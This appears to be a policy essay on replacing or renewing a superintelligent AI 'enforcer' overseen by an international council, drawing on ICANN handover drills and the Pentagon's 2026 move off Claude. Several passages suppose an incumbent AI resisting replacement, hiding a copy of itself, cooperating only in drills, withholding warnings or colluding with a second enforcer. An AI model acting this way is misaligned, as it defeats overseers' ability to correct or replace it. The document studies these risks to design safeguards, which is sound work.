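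The US government cancelled the alternate F-35 engine in 2011. Bolkcom had observed that its costs were immediate and its benefits about a decade away. A second enforcer would also look wasteful after eight quiet years, so the founders should probably secure its funding in the treaty rather than leave it to each year's budget.

Engines are also easier to duplicate than enforcers. Camm and Glennan (1993), in *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines*, attribute the success partly to low technological risk, since both companies were making small changes to existing designs. Both companies also wanted the orders. If the enforcers did not care how much work they were given, the council could still compare and replace them, but competition would produce little of the extra effort it drew from Pratt & Whitney.

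### Territory, function or turns

The council could divide the work in at least three ways.

| Division | What each enforcer practises | What the council can compare | If it dismisses one |
|---|---|---|---|
| By territory | The whole job, in half the world | Results from different places | The other must learn new territory |
| By function | Part of the job, everywhere | Very little | Nobody does that part |
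| By turns | The whole job, half the time | Results from different years | The other takes its turn early |

Dividing the work by territory keeps both enforcers able to do every part of it. Their results can be compared only roughly, because an enforcer with more law-abiding states will find fewer projects however good it is. The council could fix this by having each enforcer also search a random tenth of the other's sites, which would let the council calculate the number of missed projects there too. It could also exchange some states between them every few years, so that neither became the only system that understood a particular government.

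One possible safeguard is to divide the work by function, and *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggests two ways to do this. In the first, separate systems guard against biological threats, block unsafe AI and negotiate between countries. In the second, modeled on the branches of the US government, one system decides what to do, another checks that the decision is within the mandate, and a third carries it out.

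The system that checks decisions might well prevent abuse, but dividing the work does not make any of the three easier to replace. Suppose one enforcer detects secret projects and another stops them. Detection is useless if nobody can stop what it finds, so losing either system causes a lapse. By the earlier figures, a council without a successor for either would tolerate 605 units of bad conduct from the pair combined before refusing renewal. This is the same limit as for a single enforcer, but either system could use up all of it alone. The pair would also break down more often. If each has a 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is almost 2 per cent.

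Suppliers discipline each other only when the buyer can use one in place of the other. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon, describes how this works even without a formal competition. If one weapon becomes too expensive, a military service can cancel it or buy more of a near substitute. It could not respond to an expensive engine by buying more wings, because wings can't do an engine's job.

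Having a separate system for each danger is less of a problem, because dismissing the one that guards against engineered viruses would leave the ban on superintelligence in force. Each lapse would be smaller, and so would each tolerance margin. But each system would still be the only one doing its job unless the council trained another to do it.

Taking turns gives both enforcers practice at the whole job and gives the council practice at switching between them, but every change is risky. A changeover to a practised successor reduces value by 6 on the earlier scale, so changing every year would reduce it by about 60 over a ten-year term, more than half the value of good service. One change in the middle of the term would reduce it by 6. The off-duty enforcer could check the other's work.

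### How much spare capacity is enough?

Being able to do the whole job is not enough if each enforcer has only half the computing power and sensors that the job requires. Suppose *N* equal systems must be able to carry on after losing one. The *N* − 1 that remain must together provide 100 per cent of what the job needs, so each must provide 1/(*N* − 1) of it. All *N* together then need a total capacity of

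*N*/(*N* − 1)

The table also gives the chance that at least one system turns out to be dangerous, if each has a separate 2 per cent chance.

| Number of enforcers | Capacity of each | Total capacity | Chance that at least one is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 100% | 200% | 4.0% |
| Three | 50% | 150% | 5.9% |
| Five | 25% | 125% | 9.6% |

Adding enforcers reduces duplication and makes a dangerous one weaker relative to the rest, but it also means more superintelligences to distrust. With two enforcers, each can police the whole world, so if one were dangerous, the other would face an equal. With five, the other four would have four times the dangerous one's capacity, provided they were willing to act together.

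Two enforcers with 200 per cent of the required capacity between them could use the spare capacity by both searching every site all the time. If the council dismissed one, the other would still cover every site, but the council would have no second opinion until it found a replacement.

A council could easily lose the protection of having two enforcers without noticing. If it sets the limit on everyone else's AI by what the two can police together, neither can cope alone, and both become indispensable. It has to set the limit by what either could police alone if the other were dismissed. Each must also be able to do this in practice. NASA, for example, paid for two crew spacecraft but could rely on only one.

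### An American and a Chinese enforcer

Neyman suggests that if the United States and China could not agree on one system, each might build its own. The Chinese enforcer would oversee the United States and its allies, and the American one would oversee everyone else, including China. Each power's system would then monitor its rival, an arrangement that is easier to trust than a promise by either power to monitor itself.

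Under this division by territory, each enforcer would be politically indispensable even if the other had the capacity to take over its work. If the council replaced the Chinese enforcer with the American one, an American system would be policing China as well as the United States. Beijing would probably prefer to keep a bad Chinese enforcer, and Washington would feel the same about an American one. A third system, which neither power had built, would give the council a replacement that both might accept for long enough to build another.

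Neyman leaves open what happens when the two enforcers disagree. In the post's example, the American enforcer wants to stop China from invading Taiwan, and the Chinese enforcer wants to stop the American one from intervening. If either may act alone, they could end up fighting each other. If both must agree before either acts, each can protect its own side by withholding consent.

A panel of judges could settle such disputes, and Neyman compares the problem to interpreting an unclear mandate. But a single enforcer that accepts the panel's authority has nobody to fight. With two, the panel's ruling holds only if the losing enforcer accepts it too, and that enforcer might have the power of a major state behind it.

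The council's narrower mandate makes deadlock less dangerous. When two enforcers disagree about whether a training run is legal, the treaty can require the developer to stop until the panel decides. A month's delay costs some money. Pausing the response to an invasion is less neutral, because the delay may let the invader win.

Agreement between the enforcers could be just as troublesome. *Competition and Technological Complexity in Procurement* notes that in recent theory, splitting production between two bidders gives them strong incentives to collude unless each is unsure of the other's costs. Two enforcers whose mandates end on the same day could both ask for wider surveillance. If the council refused both, enforcement would lapse, so the council would again have the margin of 605 that it built a second enforcer to avoid. The enforcers would not need a secret deal, since two systems with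 the same narrow task might request the same sensors anyway.

The council could end the mandates five years apart, so that it never had to replace both enforcers at once. An enforcer in mid-term that threatened to stop work in sympathy with the other would be openly breaking its mandate. Staggered terms would do less to prevent an understanding between the two governments. Washington and Beijing might each ignore the other's small violations while their enforcers policed everyone else strictly. Other states on the council could guard against that by demanding access to both systems' reports and keeping their own inspectors.

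### Seven months to replace Claude

In 2026 the Pentagon had to replace an AI model it had come to depend on. In late 2024, Anthropic had become the first AI company to get security approval for a model on the Pentagon's classified networks. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, its model, Claude, was the only large language model publicly known to operate there until early 2026. Its uses included Palantir's Maven Smart System, a platform that helps with intelligence analysis and targeting.

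Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on being able to use the model for all lawful purposes. At the end of February, President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products and allowed six months to phase them out, as WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems* reported. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and said the company would keep providing its services in the meantime. Reuters' reporting in the Air Force Times dates the formal designation to 3 March, while Fortune (2026) quotes a Pentagon statement from 5 March.

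Rivals were eager to take over, and OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another is simple. Replacing everything that people had built around Claude was slower. Palantir had used Anthropic's coding tool to create many of Maven's prompts and automated workflows, and would have to rebuild parts of the software. One contractor told Reuters that recertifying systems for military use could take months. Joe Saunders, who runs another contractor, said it could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaced an existing one. Meanwhile, some staff went back to searching data by hand in Excel.

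Some users also delayed on purpose. A Pentagon technologist said colleagues were still building workflows with Claude and were in no hurry to replace it. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, betting on a settlement before the deadline. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, worried that people would keep checking for Claude's familiar mistakes while its replacement made new ones.

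In a memo dated 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer had already allowed units to apply to keep Claude beyond six months in "rare and extraordinary circumstances". The work had to be critical to national security operations, with "no viable alternative" to Claude (Alper, 2026, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*). Such a rule is sensible in an emergency, but it favours units that have prepared no alternative. A council that allowed similar exceptions for its enforcer would have to make states show that they had tried to do without it.

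On 17 March the Pentagon's AI chief said it would take more than a month even to start moving operations in Iran to other models, according to *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (Bloomberg, 2026). By 10 September about 90 per cent of the work had moved, Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said all the Maven work had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month.

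The courts did not settle whether the government could treat Anthropic this way. According to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026), a judge in California struck down the blacklisting on 27 August but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that an appeals court upheld a designation under a different law a month later.

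On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, which Hegseth had promised would happen by the end of August. Hronika.info's *Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё ещё на посту* (2026) reports that the BBC's sources, who included former military personnel and contractors, said Claude was still in active use for analysing data the week before. That is hard to reconcile with a calm migration that was nearly finished in early September, though the remaining tenth may have included some important work. BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) says the Pentagon used Claude for intelligence analysis through Maven, but Michael had said that Maven moved months earlier. Officials had a reason to minimise the difficulty of the change, while contractors who liked Claude had a reason to emphasise it.

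Either way, the replacement took about seven months, even though the Pentagon was determined, had several capable rivals to choose from and could keep the old model running during the changeover. An enforcer's council might have none of these advantages. It would also have to worry about whether the enforcer would resist replacement or refuse to give up its weapons. The Pentagon's quarrel was with a company, no AI resisted, and Claude, which summarised information, had no connection to weapons.

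Michael called it a mistake to have been "solely reliant on one model", whichever company made it, and said the Pentagon's main aim was now to have several. He also said that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both, and that each model suited different missions. If each model ends up with its own missions, the Pentagon will have divided the work by function, and losing any one model could again mean months of rebuilding and recertification. To avoid that, it would have to certify a second model for each important task and have people use it regularly.

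## Can a handover be rehearsed until a lapse is safe?

A successor counts as practised only if it has done the incumbent's work. The council can arrange this before a crisis by holding drills in which a standby, or the second of two enforcers, takes over the incumbent's work and later gives it back. On the scale used earlier, replacing an untried successor with a practised one shrinks the tolerance margin from 105 to 6. But every full drill moves great power between two superintelligences, so the council has to weigh what it would learn against the danger the drill would add.

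### From escrow to a published report

| Step | What the council learns | What the incumbent could distort |
|---|---|---|
| Escrow of data and keys | Whether anyone else can open the files and log in to the sensors | Leave out keys or deposit stale files |
| Successor runs in parallel, without authority | Where the two systems' verdicts differ | Filter the data that the successor receives |
| Transfer of one region | Whether the successor can act as well as judge | Steer the council towards an unusually easy or hard region |
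| Full transfer for a month | Whether anything still depends on the incumbent | Secretly help the successor, or withhold a warning |
| Return | Whether the successor gives up its authority | Blame the successor for damage and ask for new powers to repair it |
| Published report | Whether anyone fixed the faults from the last drill | Have embarrassing faults classified as secret |

With escrow, the incumbent regularly deposits its data, keys and software with a third party, which releases them if the council replaces the incumbent. The third party can confirm that a deposit arrived and that the files open, but not that they are complete. The only convincing test is to build a working system from the deposit alone. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies interrupt dangerous systems, similarly recommends that institutions using AI agents keep offline copies of essential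 records, out of the agents' reach, and test whether they can restore them.

Running the successor in parallel adds little safety risk because the successor has no power to act, but its verdicts are informative only if it reaches them independently of the incumbent.

A less obvious problem with the third and fourth steps is that probably nothing will happen during them. Suppose the incumbent finds 40 secret projects in ten years, as in the earlier example, and a tenth of them are in one region. If projects turn up at random, there is about a 97 per cent chance that none will turn up during a one-month transfer of that region. Even if the transfer covered the whole world, the chance would be about 72 per cent. Inspectors would therefore have to plant decoys without telling either system, for instance by buying chips through shell companies and installing them in a disguised warehouse.

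If the incumbent keeps advising the successor during the full transfer, nobody learns whether the successor can manage alone. But if the incumbent switches off, the world loses an experienced observer. As a compromise, the incumbent could keep watching and write its findings to a sealed file that a few officials may open in an emergency. After the drill, the council can compare the file with what the successor found.

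The return to the incumbent matters even if the council expects to like the successor. A drill is much safer if the council can end it early, which it can do only if the successor gives up its authority on request and the incumbent can resume with up-to-date records.

Publication makes the faults harder to forget. PTI, which maintains the central records of the internet's naming system, is required by its contract to test its emergency plan every year and publish a report within 90 days, according to its *Contingency and Continuity of Operations Plan Test Report* (2025). A council could not publish everything, because a list of unwatched sites would help the groups it is looking for. It could immediately publish how long each step took and the number of faults, then describe the faults once they were fixed.

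### Three drills at ICANN

ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's naming system, has rehearsed handovers of this kind. A company called a registry runs each top-level domain, the last part of an internet address, such as .com. ICANN (2017) lists five functions that a registry must keep going: answering address lookups, keeping the answers digitally signed, taking registrations, running a public directory, and depositing its data in escrow. If any function is down for too long, ICANN may bring in an emergency operator, which works from the escrowed data.

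*EBERO Exercises* (Arias, 2017) gives the results of three live drills, each with a different emergency operator. Times are in hours from the start of the simulated emergency.

| Milestone | January 2016 | April 2017 | September 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookups work on the new operator's servers | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| The public can reach those servers | 8 | 29 | 8 |
| ICANN obtains the escrowed data | 32 | 68 | 38 |
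| Registration works again | 47 | 70 | 114 |
| Escrow deposits resume, ending the drill | 142 | 195 | 195 |
| Problems found | 44 | 37 | 20 |

In April 2017, ICANN spent 68 of the 70 hours before registration worked again obtaining the data. The new operator then needed less than three hours. A council that tested only its successor's ability would have missed the main cause of the delay, the people and procedures around the successor.

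Problems fell by more than half over the three drills, but the last drill took longer than the first. One likely reason is that ICANN practiced three times while each operator practiced only once. A council that rotated its successors would have the same difficulty, because it would become good at running handovers but each successor would still be new to the job.

Each of the three domains was about to close, had one registered name and no customers, and belonged to a company that agreed to the drill. The first was .doosan, which a Korean conglomerate had never used, according to Domain Incite's *ICANN tests emergency registry with dead dot-brand*. An ICANN review document concludes that the drills help show that the process works as intended. That is fair for the procedure itself, but the drills could not show how a handover goes when customers depend on the service or the owner objects.

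### Seven real takeovers

ICANN has since used the emergency operators in a real failure. The first case was .wed, whose owner, Atgron, sold addresses to engaged couples for about $50 a year. It planned to charge $30,000 for renewal after two years, to free the addresses for other couples with the same names. By late 2017 only 39 names were left and Atgron's contract with its technical supplier was running out. According to Domain Incite's *Four more gTLDs in emergency measures*, Atgron switched off its public directory for a week, apparently on purpose, to trigger an emergency takeover that would keep its customers' addresses working. The British registry Nominet took over that December.

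Atgron then fought the termination of its contract for almost three years, through mediation and arbitration, until ICANN ended the contract in October 2020. The service did not lapse during the dispute because Nominet was already running it. If a council expects an incumbent or its developer to contest a dismissal, the treaty could follow this precedent by transferring the work on the night of the vote and letting the incumbent's side appeal afterwards.

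The other takeovers were also small. The owner of .desi gave up in 2023, when the domain had 1,743 names. In July 2024 ICANN took over .nowruz, which had about a dozen names, and four more domains that had none. Their owner had apparently stopped paying its supplier. *Six more gTLDs shown the door, five may be auctioned* (Murphy, 2025) reports that ICANN terminated the contracts about six months later.

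ICANN has been more patient with a larger domain. The .gdn registry had about 11,000 names in 2022, and its directory had repeatedly been down long enough to justify a takeover. ICANN sent breach notices, but .gdn was not among the seven domains in emergency operation in mid-2024. The registry repaired at least one of the failures itself, so ICANN's patience may have been reasonable. Still, ICANN has never made an emergency transfer of a domain that many people depend on.

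It also approved three emergency operators, but Nominet ended up running all seven domains. The other two have handled no real cases, so Nominet, as the most experienced standby, could itself become indispensable.

### A key change that stopped two weeks early

ICANN also manages a cryptographic key at the top of the naming system. Servers called resolvers look up internet addresses for users, and many of them check a chain of digital signatures that starts with this key. If ICANN switched to a new key and a resolver still trusted only the old one, the resolver's users could not reach any address. About 750 million people relied on resolvers that checked these signatures, according to SIDN's *Root KSK rollover postponed*.

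ICANN had used the same key since 2010. It began planning the first change in 2014 and set the date for 11 October 2017. For most of that time, it could not tell which resolvers had adopted the new key. Engineers published a reporting method only in April 2017, and one of its designers, writing for CircleID (2017), recalled expecting it to come too late to affect the change. But by September, 6 to 8 per cent of the resolvers that reported seemed not to trust the new key, according to APNIC's *Analyzing the KSK roll* (2018). ICANN postponed the change about two weeks before it was due.

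ICANN could postpone the change easily because its plan had always included a way to back out. It then published a revised plan, invited public comments, sought its board's approval and made the change exactly a year late. Three days later, it knew of fewer than ten reports of trouble, mostly minor, and two outages at internet providers that might have been related, according to its *Root Zone KSK Rollover update* (2018). The community had agreed in advance how much disruption would justify going back to the old key, and ICANN's *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) reported that the problems were far below that level.

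It is hard to say whether the delay prevented a disaster. The extra year may have given operators time to update, or the early reports may have exaggerated the danger. ICANN later called the signals confusing. A council will often have to decide on similarly poor evidence, and it can reasonably postpone a drill if the incumbent is still doing its job.

The second change took place on 11 October 2026. ICANN had published the new key almost two years earlier and says that more than 95 per cent of reporting resolvers had adopted it by the summer. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) reports that the change went as planned but affected some systems. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* mentions mail servers where messages piled up and a router that had only the old key. ICANN will not revoke the old key until January 2027,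 which leaves it three months to reverse the change.

So even a second attempt with long notice ran into equipment that nobody had updated. An enforcer's council should expect the same problem with thousands of sensors and national agencies. Replacing an enforcer differs in that ICANN controlled both keys, and an enforcer might resist replacement, which a key cannot do.

### Making refusal less dangerous

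Drills improve the successor. A council can also improve what happens if it refuses renewal and the successor is not ready.

One measure is a caretaker mode, in which an enforcer keeps only the powers needed to prevent immediate disaster. It might keep monitoring known data centres and blocking clear violations, but not add sensors, upgrade itself or open new kinds of investigation. In the simple voting model from earlier, a council that wants 10 units of surveillance accepts up to 20 if refusing leaves it with none, but only 14 if a caretaker still provides 6. Oregon's safety net for school budgets limited what officials could get approved in the same way.

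The council would have to decide which system acts as caretaker. If it is the incumbent, the arrangement helps in a dispute over terms, but not when the members think it is dishonest. If it is a standby, reduced powers also limit the damage an inexperienced system could do.

Caretakers can stay for a long time. ICANN (2021) reported that owners of .wed addresses could not renew them under emergency operation, and it hoped to find a permanent successor by the end of that year. It had not found one by July 2024. IANA's *Delegation Record for .WED* describes the domain as being in "caretaker operations". Nobody had much reason to hurry, because only a few dozen names were at stake. States might feel the same about a caretaker enforcer that kept them safe and rarely questioned them, so its mandate should have an end date too.

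A short automatic extension is a simpler measure. If the delegates miss the deadline, the incumbent carries on for, say, six months. That is long enough to start a cold standby, so the extension would reduce the tolerance margin for that kind of standby from 30 to about 5. This works only if the council can trust the incumbent for another six months.

The danger is that one extension leads to another. Perez proposes that emergency orders to stop an AI system should expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that they are necessary. The council could be stricter and allow only one extension per term, with the incumbent limited to caretaker powers so that it would gain nothing from delaying the vote.

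The third measure is a minimum service that needs no AI. Perez argues that hospitals, banks and utilities should have a legal duty to keep essential services going while an AI system is stopped. The duty would cover only a minimum level defined in advance for each sector, enough to sort patients by urgency, authorise payments or keep the water running. Perez adds that the supervising authority needs its own plan for minimum service, because otherwise it could not act without the systems it may have to stop.

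Perez's idea also applies to enforcers, though Perez does not discuss them. People could not search for hidden projects as well as a superintelligence can, but they might be able to enforce a much cruder rule. During a lapse, every large data centre could shut down except for a short list of essential ones, with inspectors at the gates reading the electricity meters. It is easier to verify that a data centre is shut down than that a training run is legal. The shutdown would be very expensive, and it would not stop a group whose data centre nobody knew about.

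Suppose a minimum service halved the added risk when no successor exists, from 5 percentage points to 2.5. The tolerance margin would fall from 605 to 355, before counting losses from the shutdown. The council would still tolerate terrible conduct, so a minimum service is a poor substitute for a successor. It is more useful for covering a few days between enforcers, and practising it would slow the loss of human skill.

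### Stopping a system is not replacing it

AI companies and governments have recent experience of stopping models. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5, released three days earlier, and the related Mythos 5. Perez recounts that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It then trained a filter against the weakness the government had cited, and access returned in stages, the last on 1 July.

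In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the most dangerous level on its scale for hacking ability. The company continued development but paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and confined the model to isolated test environments.

These episodes show that a company can stop a model within hours and bring it back under conditions. But neither company had to find an immediate replacement. Users who lost Fable 5 had other models, and the unfinished model was not yet doing a job that needed covering. When a council stops its enforcer, enforcement lapses, and a faster off switch would only make the lapse begin sooner.

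Perez surveyed forty instruments of AI governance and found that only seven had binding requirements to stop a system. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. In a drill, the council would have to answer all three questions, because it would need to stop the incumbent's work, protect the records and decide who may order the incumbent's return.

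The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks to have exit plans for outside technology services that support critical functions. A bank must identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier, or in-house, without disrupting its business. The contract must include a transition period in which the old supplier keeps providing the service, much like the extension described above. Banks must also test their exit plans sufficiently, but a test can fall well short of an actual switch. ICANN's drills suggest why that matters, since a plan on paper might have allowed only a few hours for getting data out of escrow.

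### How much danger is a drill worth?

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a real handover in any term, and practice cuts the risk that a handover leads to catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent. Practice then reduces the risk per term by

0.1 × (1% − 0.01%) = 0.099%

If the council holds five drills a term and each carries a risk of about 0.02 per cent, or one in 5,000, the drills cancel this gain.

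The council could never measure such a small risk directly, but it can compare it with the risk of a lapse with no successor, which adds 5 percentage points over ten years. If that risk builds up evenly, 0.02 per cent is what the world would face in about two weeks with no enforcer. A drill that went wrong and left everything unwatched for a week would therefore be within the limit. ICANN's drills took six to eight days to restore every function. The comparison does not cover a successor that misuses its temporary authority, which could be far worse than a lapse.

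This calculation counts practice as useful only if a real handover takes place. But the smaller tolerance margin also matters in the nine terms out of ten without a handover, because an incumbent that wanted to stay would have to keep its conduct at 94 or above, rather than −5 or above.

Suppose the incumbent would let its conduct slip to 80 without drills. Drills would keep it at 94 or above, a gain of 14 in nine terms out of ten, or 12.6 on average. A catastrophe subtracts 10,000, so reducing its risk adds another 9.9. The table shows how the acceptable risk depends on how the incumbent would behave without drills.

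| Incumbent's conduct without drills | Gain per term from drills | Break-even risk for each of five drills |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 9.9 | 0.02% |
| Slips to 80 | 22.5 | 0.045% |
| Falls to −5 | 99 | 0.2% |

The first calculation is right if the incumbent would behave perfectly anyway, but if it would fully exploit its position, the council could accept drills ten times as dangerous. The council cannot know which kind of incumbent it has, which is a reason to drill.

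The drills also have ordinary costs. Each changeover costs 5 units, as assumed earlier, so a full drill, which requires a transfer and a return, costs 10. Five full drills would cost 50, which is more than they gain in the first two rows. The council could instead hold one full drill and four regional ones each term. If a regional drill costs a tenth as much as a full one, the total falls to 14. This mix is worthwhile if the incumbent would have slipped to 80, but not if it would have stayed at 100. If the council puts the harm of a catastrophe at 100,000 instead of 10,000, the safer handover alone is worth 99 a term, and these costs hardly matter.

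Most drills should therefore be partial. The successor can run in parallel all the time, take over a region every year or two, and run everything once a term.

### An incumbent that cooperates only in drills

In a drill, the incumbent knows it will get its work back, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it would act in a real dismissal. ICANN's drills had the same limitation, because the owners had agreed to them.

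The council can rely less on the incumbent's cooperation by practising handovers without it. In some drills, the successor would start from the escrowed files alone, while people cut off the incumbent's access to sensors and networks. Perez argues that the means of checking and carrying out a stop order should be independent of the system being stopped, so that the system can neither decide whether a valid order applies to it nor disable the mechanism. If a successor can take over under these conditions, a resentful incumbent can do less harm by refusing to help.

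The council could also make one drill real by holding the full transfer in the last month of the term and voting while the successor is in charge. The incumbent would not know whether it was coming back. If the members refused renewal, the changeover would already have happened. If they renewed, the incumbent would return as in any other drill. The council would have to be just as careful about the successor, which would be in charge during the vote and might not want to give the work back.

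A drill is good evidence that the successor can do the work, but the council needs other evidence that the incumbent will let it take over. An incumbent that had hidden a copy of itself in an unknown data centre could take part in every drill and keep the copy inactive until a real dismissal. It would also learn from each drill which keys people revoke first and how long they take, though varying the order would help a little.

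Hostile groups could also wait for a drill. If knowing the dates let them concentrate a tenth of a lapse's ten-year danger in one fortnight, a drill that failed completely would carry a risk of 0.5 per cent instead of 0.02 per cent. The council could choose the dates at random, tell only a few people, and publish the report afterwards. It could also let the incumbent keep watching during most drills, so that a group would gain little by moving early. If training a superintelligence takes months, a group could not finish one during a one-month drill unless it had done most of the work while the incumbent was in charge.

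The council cannot hide the date of the renewal vote, so a patient group would do better to wait for it than to guess when secret drills will take place. This is another reason to complete the full transfer before the vote. By the time the group was ready to act, the successor would have been at work for several weeks.
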